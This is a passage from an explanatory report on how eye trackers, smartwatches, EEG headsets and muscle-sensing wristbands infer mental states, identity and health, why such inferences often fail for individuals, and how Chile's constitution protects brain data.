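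An app can learn a lot about a user by choosing what to show and comparing how the user's eyes respond. *EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a social app that displays messages about debt relief among other content. If a user looks at those messages for an unusually long time, the app could guess that the user has money problems and target them with loan advertisements. The guess may be wrong, but an advertiser can profit from guesses that are only somewhat better than chance. Laboratory studies have also linked viewing time and pupil responses to sexual orientation, with more consistent pupil results in men. Those studies used carefully selected images, so they don't show that a headset could infer orientation from everyday use.

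Reading gives clearer results because eye tracking shows which word the person is looking at. Readers tend to pause longer on difficult words and go back to them more often. In a 2016 study, Mattias Nilsson Benfatto and colleagues analyzed the eye movements of 185 Swedish schoolchildren, each recorded during less than a minute of reading. From the eye movements alone, their models distinguished children at high risk of lasting reading difficulties from those at low risk with about 96% accuracy.

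That number would probably be lower in an ordinary classroom. The researchers chose high-risk children who already had trouble decoding words and compared them with a low-risk group, leaving out many borderline cases. People reading in a second language may also pause and go back a lot, so a model trained only on native speakers could mistake their inexperience with the language for a learning disorder.

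### Personality

The best-known evidence on personality comes from *Eye Movements During Everyday Behavior Predict Personality Traits* (Hoppe, Loetscher and colleagues, 2018). Students and staff at an Australian university wore an eye tracker while they walked to a campus shop, bought something and came back, then filled in personality questionnaires. The study had usable recordings from 42 people, about 12 minutes each. Hoppe and colleagues divided the scores for each trait into low, medium and high, and trained a decoder to predict which range each person's score fell in, testing it on people outside the training data.

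The study measured the decoder's performance with the F1 score, which combines how often a prediction is right with how many of the true cases it finds. Guessing would give about 33%. The decoder scored 49% for extraversion, 46% for agreeableness, 43% for conscientiousness and 40% for neuroticism. For openness it scored 31%, slightly worse than guessing. These results suggest that eye movements contain some information about personality, but the decoder would misjudge many individuals even on extraversion.

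Some of that information may also reflect what people were doing. The decoder's predictions for the same people agreed less closely between the walk and the shop than between the first and second halves of the recording.

Later studies haven't made the case much stronger. Le Bras, Allibe and Doré-Mazars (2024), in *The way we look at an image or a webpage*, tested 91 people and found that extraversion, the trait Hoppe and colleagues had predicted best, did not correlate with any of the study's measures of viewing behaviour. In *Visual exploration dynamics are low-dimensional and driven by intrinsic factors*, a model that combined age, sex, education, cognitive tests and personality explained only about 12% of the variation between people in a summary measure of their eye movements.

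### Autism, concussion and brain disease

A few medical tests that use eye tracking have passed regulatory review. In 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared EarliPoint as an aid to diagnosing autism in children aged 16 to 30 months. The child watches videos of social interaction while a tracker records their gaze, and software compares it with reference data. In a 2023 study, Warren Jones and colleagues compared the results with expert diagnoses for 475 children at six specialist clinics. The test identified 71% of the children whom experts diagnosed as autistic (its sensitivity) and ruled out autism in 81% of the others (its specificity). The clinics saw children whose doctors or parents already had concerns, so many of the 475 were autistic. Autism is less common among toddlers in general, so if clinics used the test on all of them, most positive results would be false.

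The FDA authorized EyeBOX, an aid to diagnosing concussion, in 2018. Patients watch a video that moves around a screen for less than four minutes. According to the test's approved description, people with and without concussion can get a positive result, so the test is more useful for helping to rule concussion out. Both devices support a clinician who also examines the patient.

Researchers have found unusual eye movements in many other conditions, including Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and depression. Most of this work shows differences between groups in controlled settings. Two groups can really differ and still overlap so much that the measurement can't diagnose anyone.

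Headsets could make controlled tests easier, but the conditions would still need to be controlled. *Development and pilot evaluation of a binocular virtual reality Headset-Based pupillometer* describes a test of the pupil's light reflex in a nearly dark room, after the eyes have had five minutes to adapt. Software that looked for warning signs during ordinary use would also have to allow for harmless variation. About 17% of people naturally have pupils of unequal size, according to *Understanding the effects of mild traumatic brain injury*.

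### Identity

The evidence that eye tracking can reveal identity is much stronger. *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR* (Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev, 2024) used gaze recordings from 9,202 people, with a signal quality similar to that of consumer headsets. All three researchers worked with Meta's research division. Their model rejected the right person less than 3% of the time when set to accept the wrong person once in 50,000 comparisons. This meets the accuracy requirement of FIDO, an industry standard for logging in. The model needed data from both eyes and a minimum length of recording. A follow-up paper, *Ocular Authentication* (Lohr, Proulx and colleagues, 2025), combined gaze with images of the area around the eye.

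A headset can identify its wearer even without an eye tracker. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (2023) used the head and hand movements of people playing Beat Saber, a game in which they slice blocks in time to music. After training on about five minutes of movement per player, a model could pick the right player out of more than 50,000 with 94% accuracy, using 100 seconds of new movement.

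Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed research on the privacy of headset motion data, including eye movements. Of 62 papers that tested what an attacker could infer, 49 dealt with recognizing people and only seven with cognitive or emotional states. Of the 50 papers on defences, only one tried to protect cognitive or emotional states.

Ibragimov and colleagues point out that developers can often retrain an identification model to infer something else by changing only the labels. Reliable labels are easy to get for a fact such as age but much harder to get for mental states. Identification still makes mental-state inference more dangerous, because it can link recordings from supposedly anonymous accounts into a history of one person.

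### How an avatar gave away what people typed

People can type on the Apple Vision Pro by looking at a key on a virtual keyboard and tapping two fingers together. Apple's operating system doesn't share the gaze data with apps. But in a video call, the headset can show a Persona, an animated likeness that copies the wearer's eye movements.

*GAZEploit* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) showed that the eye movements of a person's avatar can reveal much of what they type by gaze. The researchers recorded 30 people's Personas, the avatars that Apple's Vision Pro headset shows in video calls, during Zoom meetings and used software to estimate where the eyes were pointing. The software's top five guesses for each character included the correct one 92% of the time for messages and 77% for passwords. It recovered complete six-digit passcodes less often, finding 8% on the first attempt and 25% within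 32 attempts.

The researchers reported the flaw to Apple, which released a fix on July 29, 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Apple Vision Pro Vulnerability Exposed Virtual Keyboard Inputs to Attackers*. The headset now suspends the Persona while the virtual keyboard is active (INCIBE, *CVE-2024-40865*, 2024). A Persona shows only what a caller would see on an ordinary video call, but it could reveal what users typed because, unlike most people on video calls, they were typing with their eyes.

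Other outputs can also reveal where a headset's wearer is looking. Maynard and colleagues estimated gaze from performance statistics that apps can routinely read, such as the frame rate. This works because some headsets save computing power by drawing only the area around the wearer's gaze in full detail. On two headsets, the average error was about 3 to 4 degrees, compared with 2 to 3 degrees for a typical headset eye tracker.

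Heo and colleagues guessed passcodes entered on a Vision Pro without using any data from the headset. They filmed the wearers and analysed the small head movements that accompany shifts of gaze. The correct code was among their top ten guesses in 10 of 18 tests. The evidence is preliminary because the three researchers were the only participants, and for one of them the correct code was never in the top ten. If the method works on other people, this weakness will be harder to fix than the one in the Persona, because restricting apps' access to data doesn't stop a wearer's head from moving.

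## What can watches, rings and wristbands tell about the mind?

Watches and rings are fairly good at measuring how aroused the body is, but arousal has many causes. In a large study of students in daily life, a popular watch's stress score barely tracked how stressed they felt. Models that use weeks of data have more success identifying people who are more likely to have depression or anxiety, to smoke or to be pregnant. Wristbands that sense muscle activity can decode hand movements accurately, but not thoughts that produce no muscle activity.

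### How a watch calculates a stress score

The gaps between a resting person's heartbeats vary, largely because the vagus nerve slows the heart more when they breathe out than when they breathe in. Under stress, the vagus nerve slows the heart less and the sympathetic nervous system speeds it up, so beats come faster and more evenly. Stress-tracking software therefore treats a fast, regular pulse as a sign of stress and a slow, variable one as a sign of rest.

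Garmin's watches use an algorithm from the company Firstbeat to turn the pulse into a stress score every three minutes, according to *The Use of Digitally Assessed Stress Levels to Model Change Processes*. Garmin labels scores of 0 to 25 as rest, 26 to 50 as low stress, 51 to 75 as medium and 76 to 100 as high. Firstbeat keeps the exact formula secret. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues note in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (2025) that the company's white paper on its method leaves out too much for anyone to reproduce the score.

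Some watches also measure skin conductance. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 measurements that Google's researchers calculate for each minute of watch data. They include heart rate, the percentage of successive gaps between beats that differ by more than 20 milliseconds, the baseline level of skin conductance, skin temperature and steps. Movement data matters because a fast pulse may come from exercise rather than stress. Garmin's watch gives no stress score while the wearer is exercising.

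A simple score of this kind could be

s = z(heart rate) − z(heart-rate variability) + z(skin conductance),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a reading exceeds the wearer's usual value. If heart rate is 1.5 above normal, variability is 1 below and skin conductance is 0.5 above, the score is 3. Commercial formulas are more complicated, but they use the same kinds of input, and none of these inputs shows whether the wearer is upset.

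Someone might score 3 before a difficult exam, but also while watching a close football match or just after climbing the stairs, when they are standing still and their heart hasn't slowed yet. Caffeine can also raise skin conductance. Siepe and colleagues cite earlier research linking such measures to both pleasant and unpleasant emotions in daily life. They also describe a study in which Garmin's stress scores stayed high for some time after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a person can lie still and worry without much change in their pulse.

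### From the laboratory to daily life

Much of the early evidence for stress detection came from experiments in which researchers caused the stress. The best-known dataset is WESAD, which Philip Schmidt and colleagues released in 2018. It contains chest and wrist sensor recordings from 15 people as they read quietly, watched funny videos, and gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of a panel. Models could distinguish the stressful part from the rest with up to 93% accuracy in people outside the training data, compared with roughly 70% for always answering "not stressed".

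The result is real, but the task was easy because the stress was strong and the researchers knew exactly when it began and ended. Speaking aloud also changes breathing, and therefore heart-rate variability, so a model could do well partly by detecting speech.

Siepe and colleagues tested a stress score in daily life. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for 85 days, and four times a day an app asked them to rate the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the watch's scores over the 30 minutes around each answer. After excluding students with too little data, they analyzed stress in 730 students, sleep in 709 and tiredness in 781.

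The main question was whether the watch's score rose when a student felt more stressed than usual. Comparing each student with themselves prevents lasting differences between people, such as a naturally fast pulse, from distorting the answer. When a student's stress rating rose by one point, the watch's score rose by an average of only 0.49 points out of 100. An increase of one standard deviation in felt stress went with an increase of 0.026 standard deviations in the score. Time of day mattered far more, with scores 19 to 23 points higher later in the day than at the morning survey. When time of day was left out of the analysis, the students' ratings explained about 0.1% of the variation in the scores.

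The relationship also differed between students. The spread that Siepe and colleagues estimated implies that, for about a third of them, the watch tended to show less stress when they felt more. The choice of time window made little difference. The team tried 15 windows, ranging from 15 minutes to four hours before, around or after each survey, and the average increase per point of felt stress stayed between 0.17 and 0.67.

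Other measures did better. Garmin's "Body Battery", which is supposed to estimate the wearer's energy, had a standardized relationship of −0.082 with feeling tired. The relationship between recorded sleep length and students' ratings of their sleep was the clearest, at 0.26. When students rated their sleep one point better than usual, the watch had typically recorded about 20 more minutes of it. This is encouraging for sleep tracking, especially since sleep length and quality are different things.

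The main problem with the watch's stress score seems to be inferring feelings from arousal, rather than measuring the body. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that Garmin's score correlated with heart rate and heart-rate variability, but was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people felt. Heart rate was more strongly associated with felt stress than the other physiological measurements were. In a comment published by Leiden University (2025), the researchers behind the student study describe the watch's stress data as "clearly not an objective measure of what we perceive as stress".

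Some features of the student study may have weakened the relationship. Students rated their stress at only 2.4 out of 7 on average, and the study excluded people with moderate or severe depression, so there may have been little serious stress to detect. A single question is also a crude measure of stress, and students typically missed about a third of the surveys. Garmin's scores were oddly distributed, with about 57% at 25 or below and a sharp break at that point. Siepe and colleagues speculate that the company may be trying to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. But an app that shows someone the score on an ordinary day is also working with mild stress and the same processed numbers.

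### What weeks of data add

Depression, smoking and pregnancy affect how people sleep, walk and exercise over weeks, so a model may be able to detect them without knowing how someone feels at a given moment. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained a model for Apple on data from 162,000 participants in the Apple Heart and Movement Study. They used 27 measures, including steps, resting heart rate, walking speed, estimated fitness and body weight. They arranged each week of data in a grid of 168 hours by 27 measures, with extra columns to mark missing values.

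Most of the EEG models described earlier learn by filling in gaps. Apple's model instead learned to recognize which weeks came from the same person. It turned each week into a list of numbers, and training adjusted the model to minimize

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(s(aᵢ, bᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(aᵢ, bⱼ)/τ)],

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the lists for two different weeks from person i, s measures how similar two lists are, N is the number of people in the batch and τ is a constant. The loss is small when a person's two weeks resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's. A second term in the training spread the lists out more evenly.

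The researchers used simple linear models to predict health information from these lists, and tested them on people outside the training data. They also tested an earlier Apple model that used the pulse waveform, and a combination of the two. The table shows the AUC for each, where 0.5 is chance. The first column of scores is for a basic model that used the averages and spreads of the 27 measures, plus age, sex and body-mass index.

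| What the model had to detect | Basic model | Behaviour | Pulse | Behaviour and pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (self-reported history) | 0.728 | 0.764 | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| Anxiety (self-reported history) | 0.754 | 0.785 | 0.806 | 0.822 |
| Current smoking | 0.777 | 0.843 | 0.859 | 0.881 |
| Use of opioid medication | 0.753 | 0.794 | 0.799 | 0.820 |
| Pregnancy | 0.804 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.921 |
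| Recent respiratory infection | 0.632 | 0.749 | 0.730 | 0.763 |
| Recent injury | 0.608 | 0.680 | 0.673 | 0.688 |

The combined model ranked a person with a history of depression above one without it about four times out of five, but the basic model already did so nearly three times out of four. Participants counted as opioid users if they said they were taking opioid medication, so the result doesn't show that the model can detect addiction.

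The behavioural model had its clearest advantage in predicting how long people slept, explaining 59% of the variation in weekly sleep duration, compared with 11% for the pulse model. Apple Watches record the pulse waveform only a few times a day, whereas the behavioural data covers every hour, including hours without steps. The result is also somewhat circular, because the "correct" sleep duration came from the watch's own movement-based algorithm, not a sleep laboratory.

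The pulse model did better than the behavioural one for depression and anxiety. It combined each person's pulse recordings from the whole study, so the result doesn't show that a momentary reading would do as well. The researchers found that the pulse was especially informative about antidepressant use. Some antidepressants directly affect the heart's rhythm, so a model could detect the medicine without detecting low mood.

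Pregnancy was the most striking success, but the result was based on only 430 pregnancies in 385 people. The model had to identify weeks from the nine months before a birth or the month after it. The overall score therefore doesn't show how well it could detect early pregnancy, when the information is usually most private. Only about 1% of the weeks in the test were positive, so even an accurate model could raise many false alarms. The combined model scored 0.926 for white participants and 0.713 for Black participants, although the second figure was based on very few pregnancies.

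### Google's larger model

Google's SensorFM is the larger and newer of the two. Narayanswamy and colleagues pretrained it on data from 5 million users of Fitbit and Pixel watches, with the same gap-filling method as many EEG models, and tested it on 13,985 other people. Its AUC was 0.726 for depression, 0.698 for anxiety and 0.712 for persistent stress, compared with 0.870 for smoking. The labels for the first three came from standard questionnaires, with a cutoff that divided people into two groups.

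These scores can't be compared directly with Apple's, because Google's depression label reflects recent symptoms while Apple's reflects a self-reported history of the condition. The choice of label matters even within Google's own results, where the model scored 0.819 for whether people took medication for depression or anxiety, noticeably higher than for the symptoms themselves.

Narayanswamy and colleagues increased both the size of the network and the number of people in its pretraining data roughly a thousandfold, which raised the AUC for depression from 0.661 to 0.726. On 34 of 35 tasks, the largest model beat a conventional model built on daily summary statistics. The team also tested giving the model's predictions to a health chatbot.

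Google's SensorFM estimated people's scores on a stress questionnaire. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.463 with the real scores, so they explained about 21% of the variation. That is far more than in the student study, but the task was different. SensorFM compared people with one another using weeks of data, while the student study tested whether Garmin scores followed each person's feelings from hour to hour. Comparing people doesn't by itself explain the stronger result, because students who felt more stressed on average did not have reliably higher Garmin scores either. SensorFM also had many more measurements to work with, including activity and sleep.

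The model may also have used life circumstances associated with stress or depression. It could estimate age with a correlation of 0.920, and it identified whether someone had a job with an AUC of 0.912 and whether they were on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme mainly for people with low incomes, with an AUC of 0.814. Unemployment and poverty are associated with depression, so a model could rank people fairly well for depression by detecting these circumstances. Such inferences are also sensitive, and few people would expect a watch to reveal them.

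Neither model has been shown to detect when a particular person is becoming depressed. Google's model predicted one label per person for each condition. Apple's tracked changes over time in pregnancy, infection, injury, diabetes and sleep, but not in mood. Narayanswamy and colleagues distinguish population-level models from forecasts for individuals, and recommend using their predictions for screening and monitoring, not to replace diagnosis.

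### Muscle signals at the wrist

Meta's wristband is designed to control devices rather than track health. Many of the muscles that move the fingers are in the forearm, so electrodes around the wrist can detect their electrical activity, and a decoder can translate it into a click, a swipe or a letter.

The movement can be very small. Meta's *A Look at the University of Utah’s Accessibility Research* explains that muscle signals can provide control even for people who can't make large movements or who have fewer than five fingers on a hand. In this sense the wristband decodes intended movements, but only after the brain has sent the intention to the muscles, not while the wearer is still considering a plan.

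heise online's *Meta turns the wrist into a computer interface* reports that people wearing the research wristband Meta described in *Nature* in 2025 could write about 21 words per minute by tracing letters with a finger. Scimex's *Could you swap your mouse and keyboard for a smart bracelet?* puts the average for typing on a phone at about 36. Adapting the wristband's decoder to a particular person improved its handwriting performance by 16%.

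The commercial version, the Neural Band, went on sale in September 2025 with Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses, starting at $799 for the package. Meta later added handwriting input as an early-access feature. Android Central's *Early Access* (2026) reports that it works best when users rest their wrist on a hard surface and print letters with their index finger. Meta's AI then corrects mistakes in the text.

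Meta insists that the band can't read thoughts, Android Central's *I've used the future of device input* reports, and the technical evidence supports this. If someone silently thinks of a word without trying to write it, the decoder has no writing movement to decode.

The data that Meta's wristband records can still be private. A handwritten message that the band decodes is as revealing as one typed on a phone. Doctors also use muscle recordings to investigate nerve and muscle disorders, so the raw signal might contain information about health. Meta's published performance results cover navigation, gestures and handwriting, and provide no evidence that the band can detect its wearer's feelings.

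## How far can an inference about one person be trusted?

A decoder can have a high published score and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Some scores are inflated because the test includes people from the training data, whom the model can recognize. Others hold only for one device or group of people, or were measured against labels that don't match what people feel. Even a decoder with none of these faults can produce mostly false alarms when the condition it is meant to detect is rare.

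### Recognizing the person instead of the condition

EEG datasets are usually small, so researchers cut each recording into segments of a few seconds and treat every segment as a separate example. If they divide the segments between the training and test sets at random, most people will have segments in both. This is a form of data leakage, meaning that information about the test set gets into the training. Segments from one person resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's, so a model can learn to recognize each person's EEG during training and repeat that person's diagnosis in the test.

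Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured how much this matters using recordings from 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 49 who had complained of memory problems but showed no impairment when tested. When two-second segments were divided randomly between the training and test sets, a neural network was 99.8% accurate. When all of a person's segments had to stay in the same set, accuracy fell to 53.0%, which was indistinguishable from guessing.

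The drop was smaller for detecting seizures in 14 patients, from 79.1% to 65.1%. Each patient's recordings contained both seizures and normal activity, so a model couldn't identify a seizure just by recognizing the patient. Brookshire and colleagues also reviewed 63 papers that used deep learning to detect neurological or psychiatric conditions from EEG, and found that only 17 clearly avoided this kind of leakage.

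Later work has found similar drops. Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, compared the two ways of splitting data for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 121 children and Parkinson's disease in 149 adults. *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection* (2025) made the same comparison for the WESAD stress recordings. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, re-examined a dataset on chronic stress for which an earlier study had reported 90%. The dataset contained only 17 people, and 14 of them had the same label in every recording, so a model could label those 14 correctly by recognizing who they were.

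| What the model had to detect | Same people in training and test (%) | New people (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's dementia | 99.8 | 53.0 | Brookshire and colleagues |
| Seizures | 79.1 | 65.1 | Brookshire and colleagues |
| ADHD | 95.6 | 61.0 | Aggul |
| Parkinson's disease | 92.0 | 56.2 | Aggul |
| Chronic stress, from EEG | 90.5 | 43–50 | Lin and colleagues |
| Stress, from chest sensors | 99.7–99.95 | 55–83 | *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection* |

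Some results hold up when models are tested properly, on people they weren't trained on. Aggul's best neural network reached 73% for ADHD in children. In the study by Lin and colleagues, a simple model based on frequency bands distinguished mental arithmetic from rest with 85% balanced accuracy. However, no model in that study scored above 56% at telling whether someone had gone 24 hours without sleep. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG Using Asymmetry-Aware Spectral Features* reports 93.5% balanced accuracy for depression. This striking result comes from a single dataset and needs to be repeated on others.

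Keeping the people in the training and test data separate doesn't remove every shortcut. If the stressed people in a small dataset happen to share some stable EEG feature, a model can learn that feature and apply it to new people from the same group. Lin and colleagues found that identity explained 13 to 89 times as much of the variation inside three EEG foundation models as it would in random data. Training the models for a particular task made identity more prominent in every case. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) argues that pretraining on thousands of people helps models handle differences between people, but these results suggest that it doesn't stop models from learning features that identify individuals.

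Average accuracy can also hide large differences between individuals. In *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) trained over 100,000 models, including many that differed only in which one person was left out of training. For some people in the Parkinson's and Alzheimer's tests, that change could move accuracy from almost zero to almost 100%. A decoder that is right 80% of the time may therefore be right about nearly every segment from most people and wrong about nearly every segment from the rest.

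### Another device, group or day

A test on new people from the same study still uses the same equipment and tasks. Liu and Ning (2026), in *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection*, also tested models across different equipment and tasks, using five skin-conductance datasets with 95 people in total. They scored models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. Every model trained on one dataset and tested on another did worse than a model trained on other people from the test dataset. On the WESAD dataset, for example, one standard method scored 0.74 when trained on other people from WESAD, but at most 0.39 when trained on a different dataset.

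In one of these transfers, the model's AUC on the new dataset was 0.83, so it usually ranked stressed segments above calm ones. But it classified 95% of the stressed segments and 97% of the calm ones as stressed, because the threshold carried over from the old dataset did not separate the two groups in the new one. Liu and Ning suggest that adjusting the threshold might correct much of the error, but a developer would normally need labeled data from the new setting to do that.

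The phrase "subject-independent" can also mislead. *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration* (2026) points out that some tests described this way let the model use the new person's unlabeled readings to set its scale. That is reasonable for a watch someone wears for months, but the results of such tests are weak evidence of how well a device would work on a stranger in the first few minutes, for example in a job interview.

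Personalized decoders need to be tested on data from another day. According to *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026), trials recorded close together share slow drifts in the signal, changes in electrode contact and the person's background brain state. Randomly splitting one person's trials into training and test sets can therefore inflate the score, even if the decoder is only meant for that person. The 68% accuracy in *A High-Density EEG Dataset for Stimulus-Driven Auditory Attention* came from this kind of split. The WESAD dataset has only one session per person, so it can't show how well personalized stress detection holds up over time.

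### The dispute over emotion labels

Better testing can't fix a label that doesn't match what people feel. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence on inferring emotions from faces. They set out four conditions for such an inference, which apply equally well to signals from the body:

- Reliability: the signal usually appears when people have the emotion.
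- Specificity: it rarely appears when they don't.
- Generalizability: both of these hold in other situations and populations.
- Validity: there is good reason to think that the person really is in that emotional state.

"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" (Barrett et al., 2019) found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that they often don't, and that they also scowl when confused or concentrating. The studies it reviewed almost never tested validity, meaning whether a person was actually in the emotional state inferred from their face. The same problem affects wearables. A meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues (2018) found no one-to-one match between any emotion category and a pattern of activity in the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and sweating.

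A classifier trained to choose between anger, fear and sadness will output one of the three even for someone who feels none of them, so its success in a study isn't enough reason to trust its inference about one person. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* describes how researchers typically choose the emotion categories in advance, pick film clips or music that separate them as clearly as possible, and then treat the classifier's success as evidence that each emotion has its own signature.

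Some researchers who defend emotion recognition reply that each emotion has a typical pattern, which varies because people hide their feelings, follow cultural rules or feel only mild emotions in a laboratory. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls this the fingerprints hypothesis and notes that real fingerprints also vary from one print to the next but can still identify a person.

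Others argue that earlier studies looked at too few emotions and relied too much on posed faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos and found that expressions predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they felt. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression had very similar meanings across cultures. Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues predicted dozens of emotions from fMRI recordings of people watching the same set of videos in *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed* (2020).

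These studies are good evidence that faces and brain activity contain information about emotion, which Barrett and colleagues don't deny. They are much weaker evidence that a device can tell what one person feels at a given moment. The study of 45,231 reactions reports "massive individual differences" in experience. Agreement about what a face means doesn't show that the person feels that way. In the fMRI study, the emotion labels came from other people's ratings of the videos, so the decoder predicted what a video typically makes people feel.

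*Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, a review from December 2025, says researchers still disagree vigorously about how many emotions or dimensions of emotion there are. The two dimensions with the widest support are arousal and pleasantness. A watch's report of high arousal is therefore better supported than a report of anxiety.

### Reasoning backwards from a signal

Experiments usually put people in a known state and measure the signal that follows. A product has to reason in the opposite direction, from the signal to the state. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, and Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, used Bayes' rule to analyse it:

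P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) / P(signal)

The probability that someone is in a mental state, given a signal, depends on how often the state produces the signal, how common the state is, and how often the signal appears for any reason. A signal that always accompanies fear is poor evidence of fear if it also accompanies exercise, surprise and laughter.

Poldrack gave the example of Broca's area, a brain region long associated with language. In a database of brain-imaging results, it was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language (19%) and 199 of 2,353 others (8%). If someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a task involves language, seeing activity in Broca's area should raise that to only 69%. Reverse inference can therefore provide some evidence, but even a famous link between a region and a function may be fairly weak evidence about a single case.

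In 2011, The New York Times published an essay claiming that brain scans showed people literally loved their iPhones, because the sound or sight of a ringing phone activated the insular cortex. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied that activity there could reflect several mental processes. They added that, in studies of decision making, it is associated more often with negative emotions than with positive ones.

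Knowing the situation can make a reverse inference (from brain or body data to a mental state) much stronger. But someone who knew that a smartwatch wearer was taking an exam would already suspect stress without the watch's data.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Bayes' rule also gives the probability that a positive result is right for one person. Suppose a decoder for some condition has 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and an employer uses it on 1,000 people, 50 of whom have the condition. It correctly flags about 43 of the 50 and wrongly flags 15% of the other 950, or about 143 people. Only about 43 of the roughly 185 flags are right, so a flagged person has about a 23% chance of having the condition.

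The general formula for the probability that a flag is right, known as the positive predictive value, is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of people who have the condition. Here it gives 0.0425 / (0.0425 + 0.1425) = 0.23.

If 500 of the 1,000 people had the condition, the same decoder would flag 425 people correctly and 75 wrongly, so a flag would be right 85% of the time. Many studies recruit similar numbers of people with and without a condition, as Brookshire and colleagues did. Flags that are usually right in such a study can be wrong most of the time among the general public, even if the decoder's error rates stay the same.

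Higher accuracy helps, but perhaps less than one might expect. If the depression decoder described above had a sensitivity and specificity of 93.5%, and 5% of the group were depressed, still only 43% of the people it flagged would actually be depressed. For the 85% decoder to reach 50% at that prevalence, its specificity would have to rise to about 95.5%.

Repeating the measurement may not help much. It averages out random noise, but someone with a naturally fast pulse or an unusual EEG can get the same false result every day.

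In the first example, a flag still raises a person's probability of having the condition from 5% to 23%, while the absence of a flag lowers it to below 1%. A 23% probability may justify offering a proper medical examination, but it doesn't justify treating the person as if they had the condition.

### Harm from true and false inferences

An inference about one person can harm them whether it is right or wrong. Suppose an employer uses data from employees' watches to estimate which of them are pregnant. If the software is right about a woman who hasn't told anyone, it invades her privacy, because she can no longer choose when to share the news and with whom. If it is wrong, her manager may falsely believe she is pregnant and pass her over for a long project.

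Better accuracy removes only the second objection. A perfect decoder would never mislead the manager, but it would expose every pregnancy, so the privacy objection grows stronger as decoders improve. Even an inaccurate decoder can threaten privacy, because weak guesses can still be profitable.

Consent can keep an inference from violating someone's privacy, but it doesn't make the inference accurate. Someone with epilepsy who chooses to wear a seizure alarm may be happy for it to detect their seizures, in which case an accurate alarm doesn't violate their privacy. But a job applicant who consents to an emotion test can still be rejected because of a false result.

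False claims about mental states can be especially hard to challenge. A woman can disprove a claim that she is pregnant by taking a test, but an employee wrongly scored as distracted by a headset may have only their own word as evidence. Their manager may have bought the headset because it seemed more objective than asking employees.

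## What has Chile's constitutional protection of brain activity achieved?

In 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered a headset company to delete one user's brain data. The reform has had few other practical effects. No regulator is clearly responsible for the scores that software computes from brain signals, and a bill with more detailed rules is still in Congress. Critics argue that ordinary privacy law could have produced the same court order.

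### What the constitution now requires

Guido Girardi, a doctor and senator, proposed the reform with four other senators in October 2020. Their motion, reprinted in Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), drew on the work of Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University. Yuste and his colleagues had called for five new human rights: mental privacy, personal identity and autonomy, free will, fair access to cognitive enhancement, and protection from biased algorithms.

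None of the five appears as a separate right in the final text. *Neuroderechos en Chile*, a critical study of the reform (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026), attributes this to the difficulty of defining terms such as "mind" and "thoughts". The Senate approved the reform's details by 39 votes to none, and the Chamber of Deputies approved the general proposal by 143 to none with one abstention.

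Law 21.383, published on October 25, 2021, added a paragraph to article 19, number 1, of the constitution, which already guaranteed the right to life and to physical and psychic integrity. The new paragraph requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect those rights. It also requires the legislature to regulate the use of technology on people, and to give special protection to brain activity and the information derived from it.

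The words about derived information matter because companies usually sell people a focus or stress score rather than their raw EEG. On any natural reading, a score computed from EEG is information derived from brain activity. The text doesn't require the information to be accurate or medical, so even a badly wrong score could qualify. But the information must come from brain activity, so a watch's stress score, which is based on the pulse, probably falls outside the phrase even if it is meant to describe the same mental state as a headset's score.

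The protection of brain activity is also mainly an instruction to lawmakers. It doesn't name a regulator, set penalties or list forbidden uses.

### Girardi's case against Emotiv

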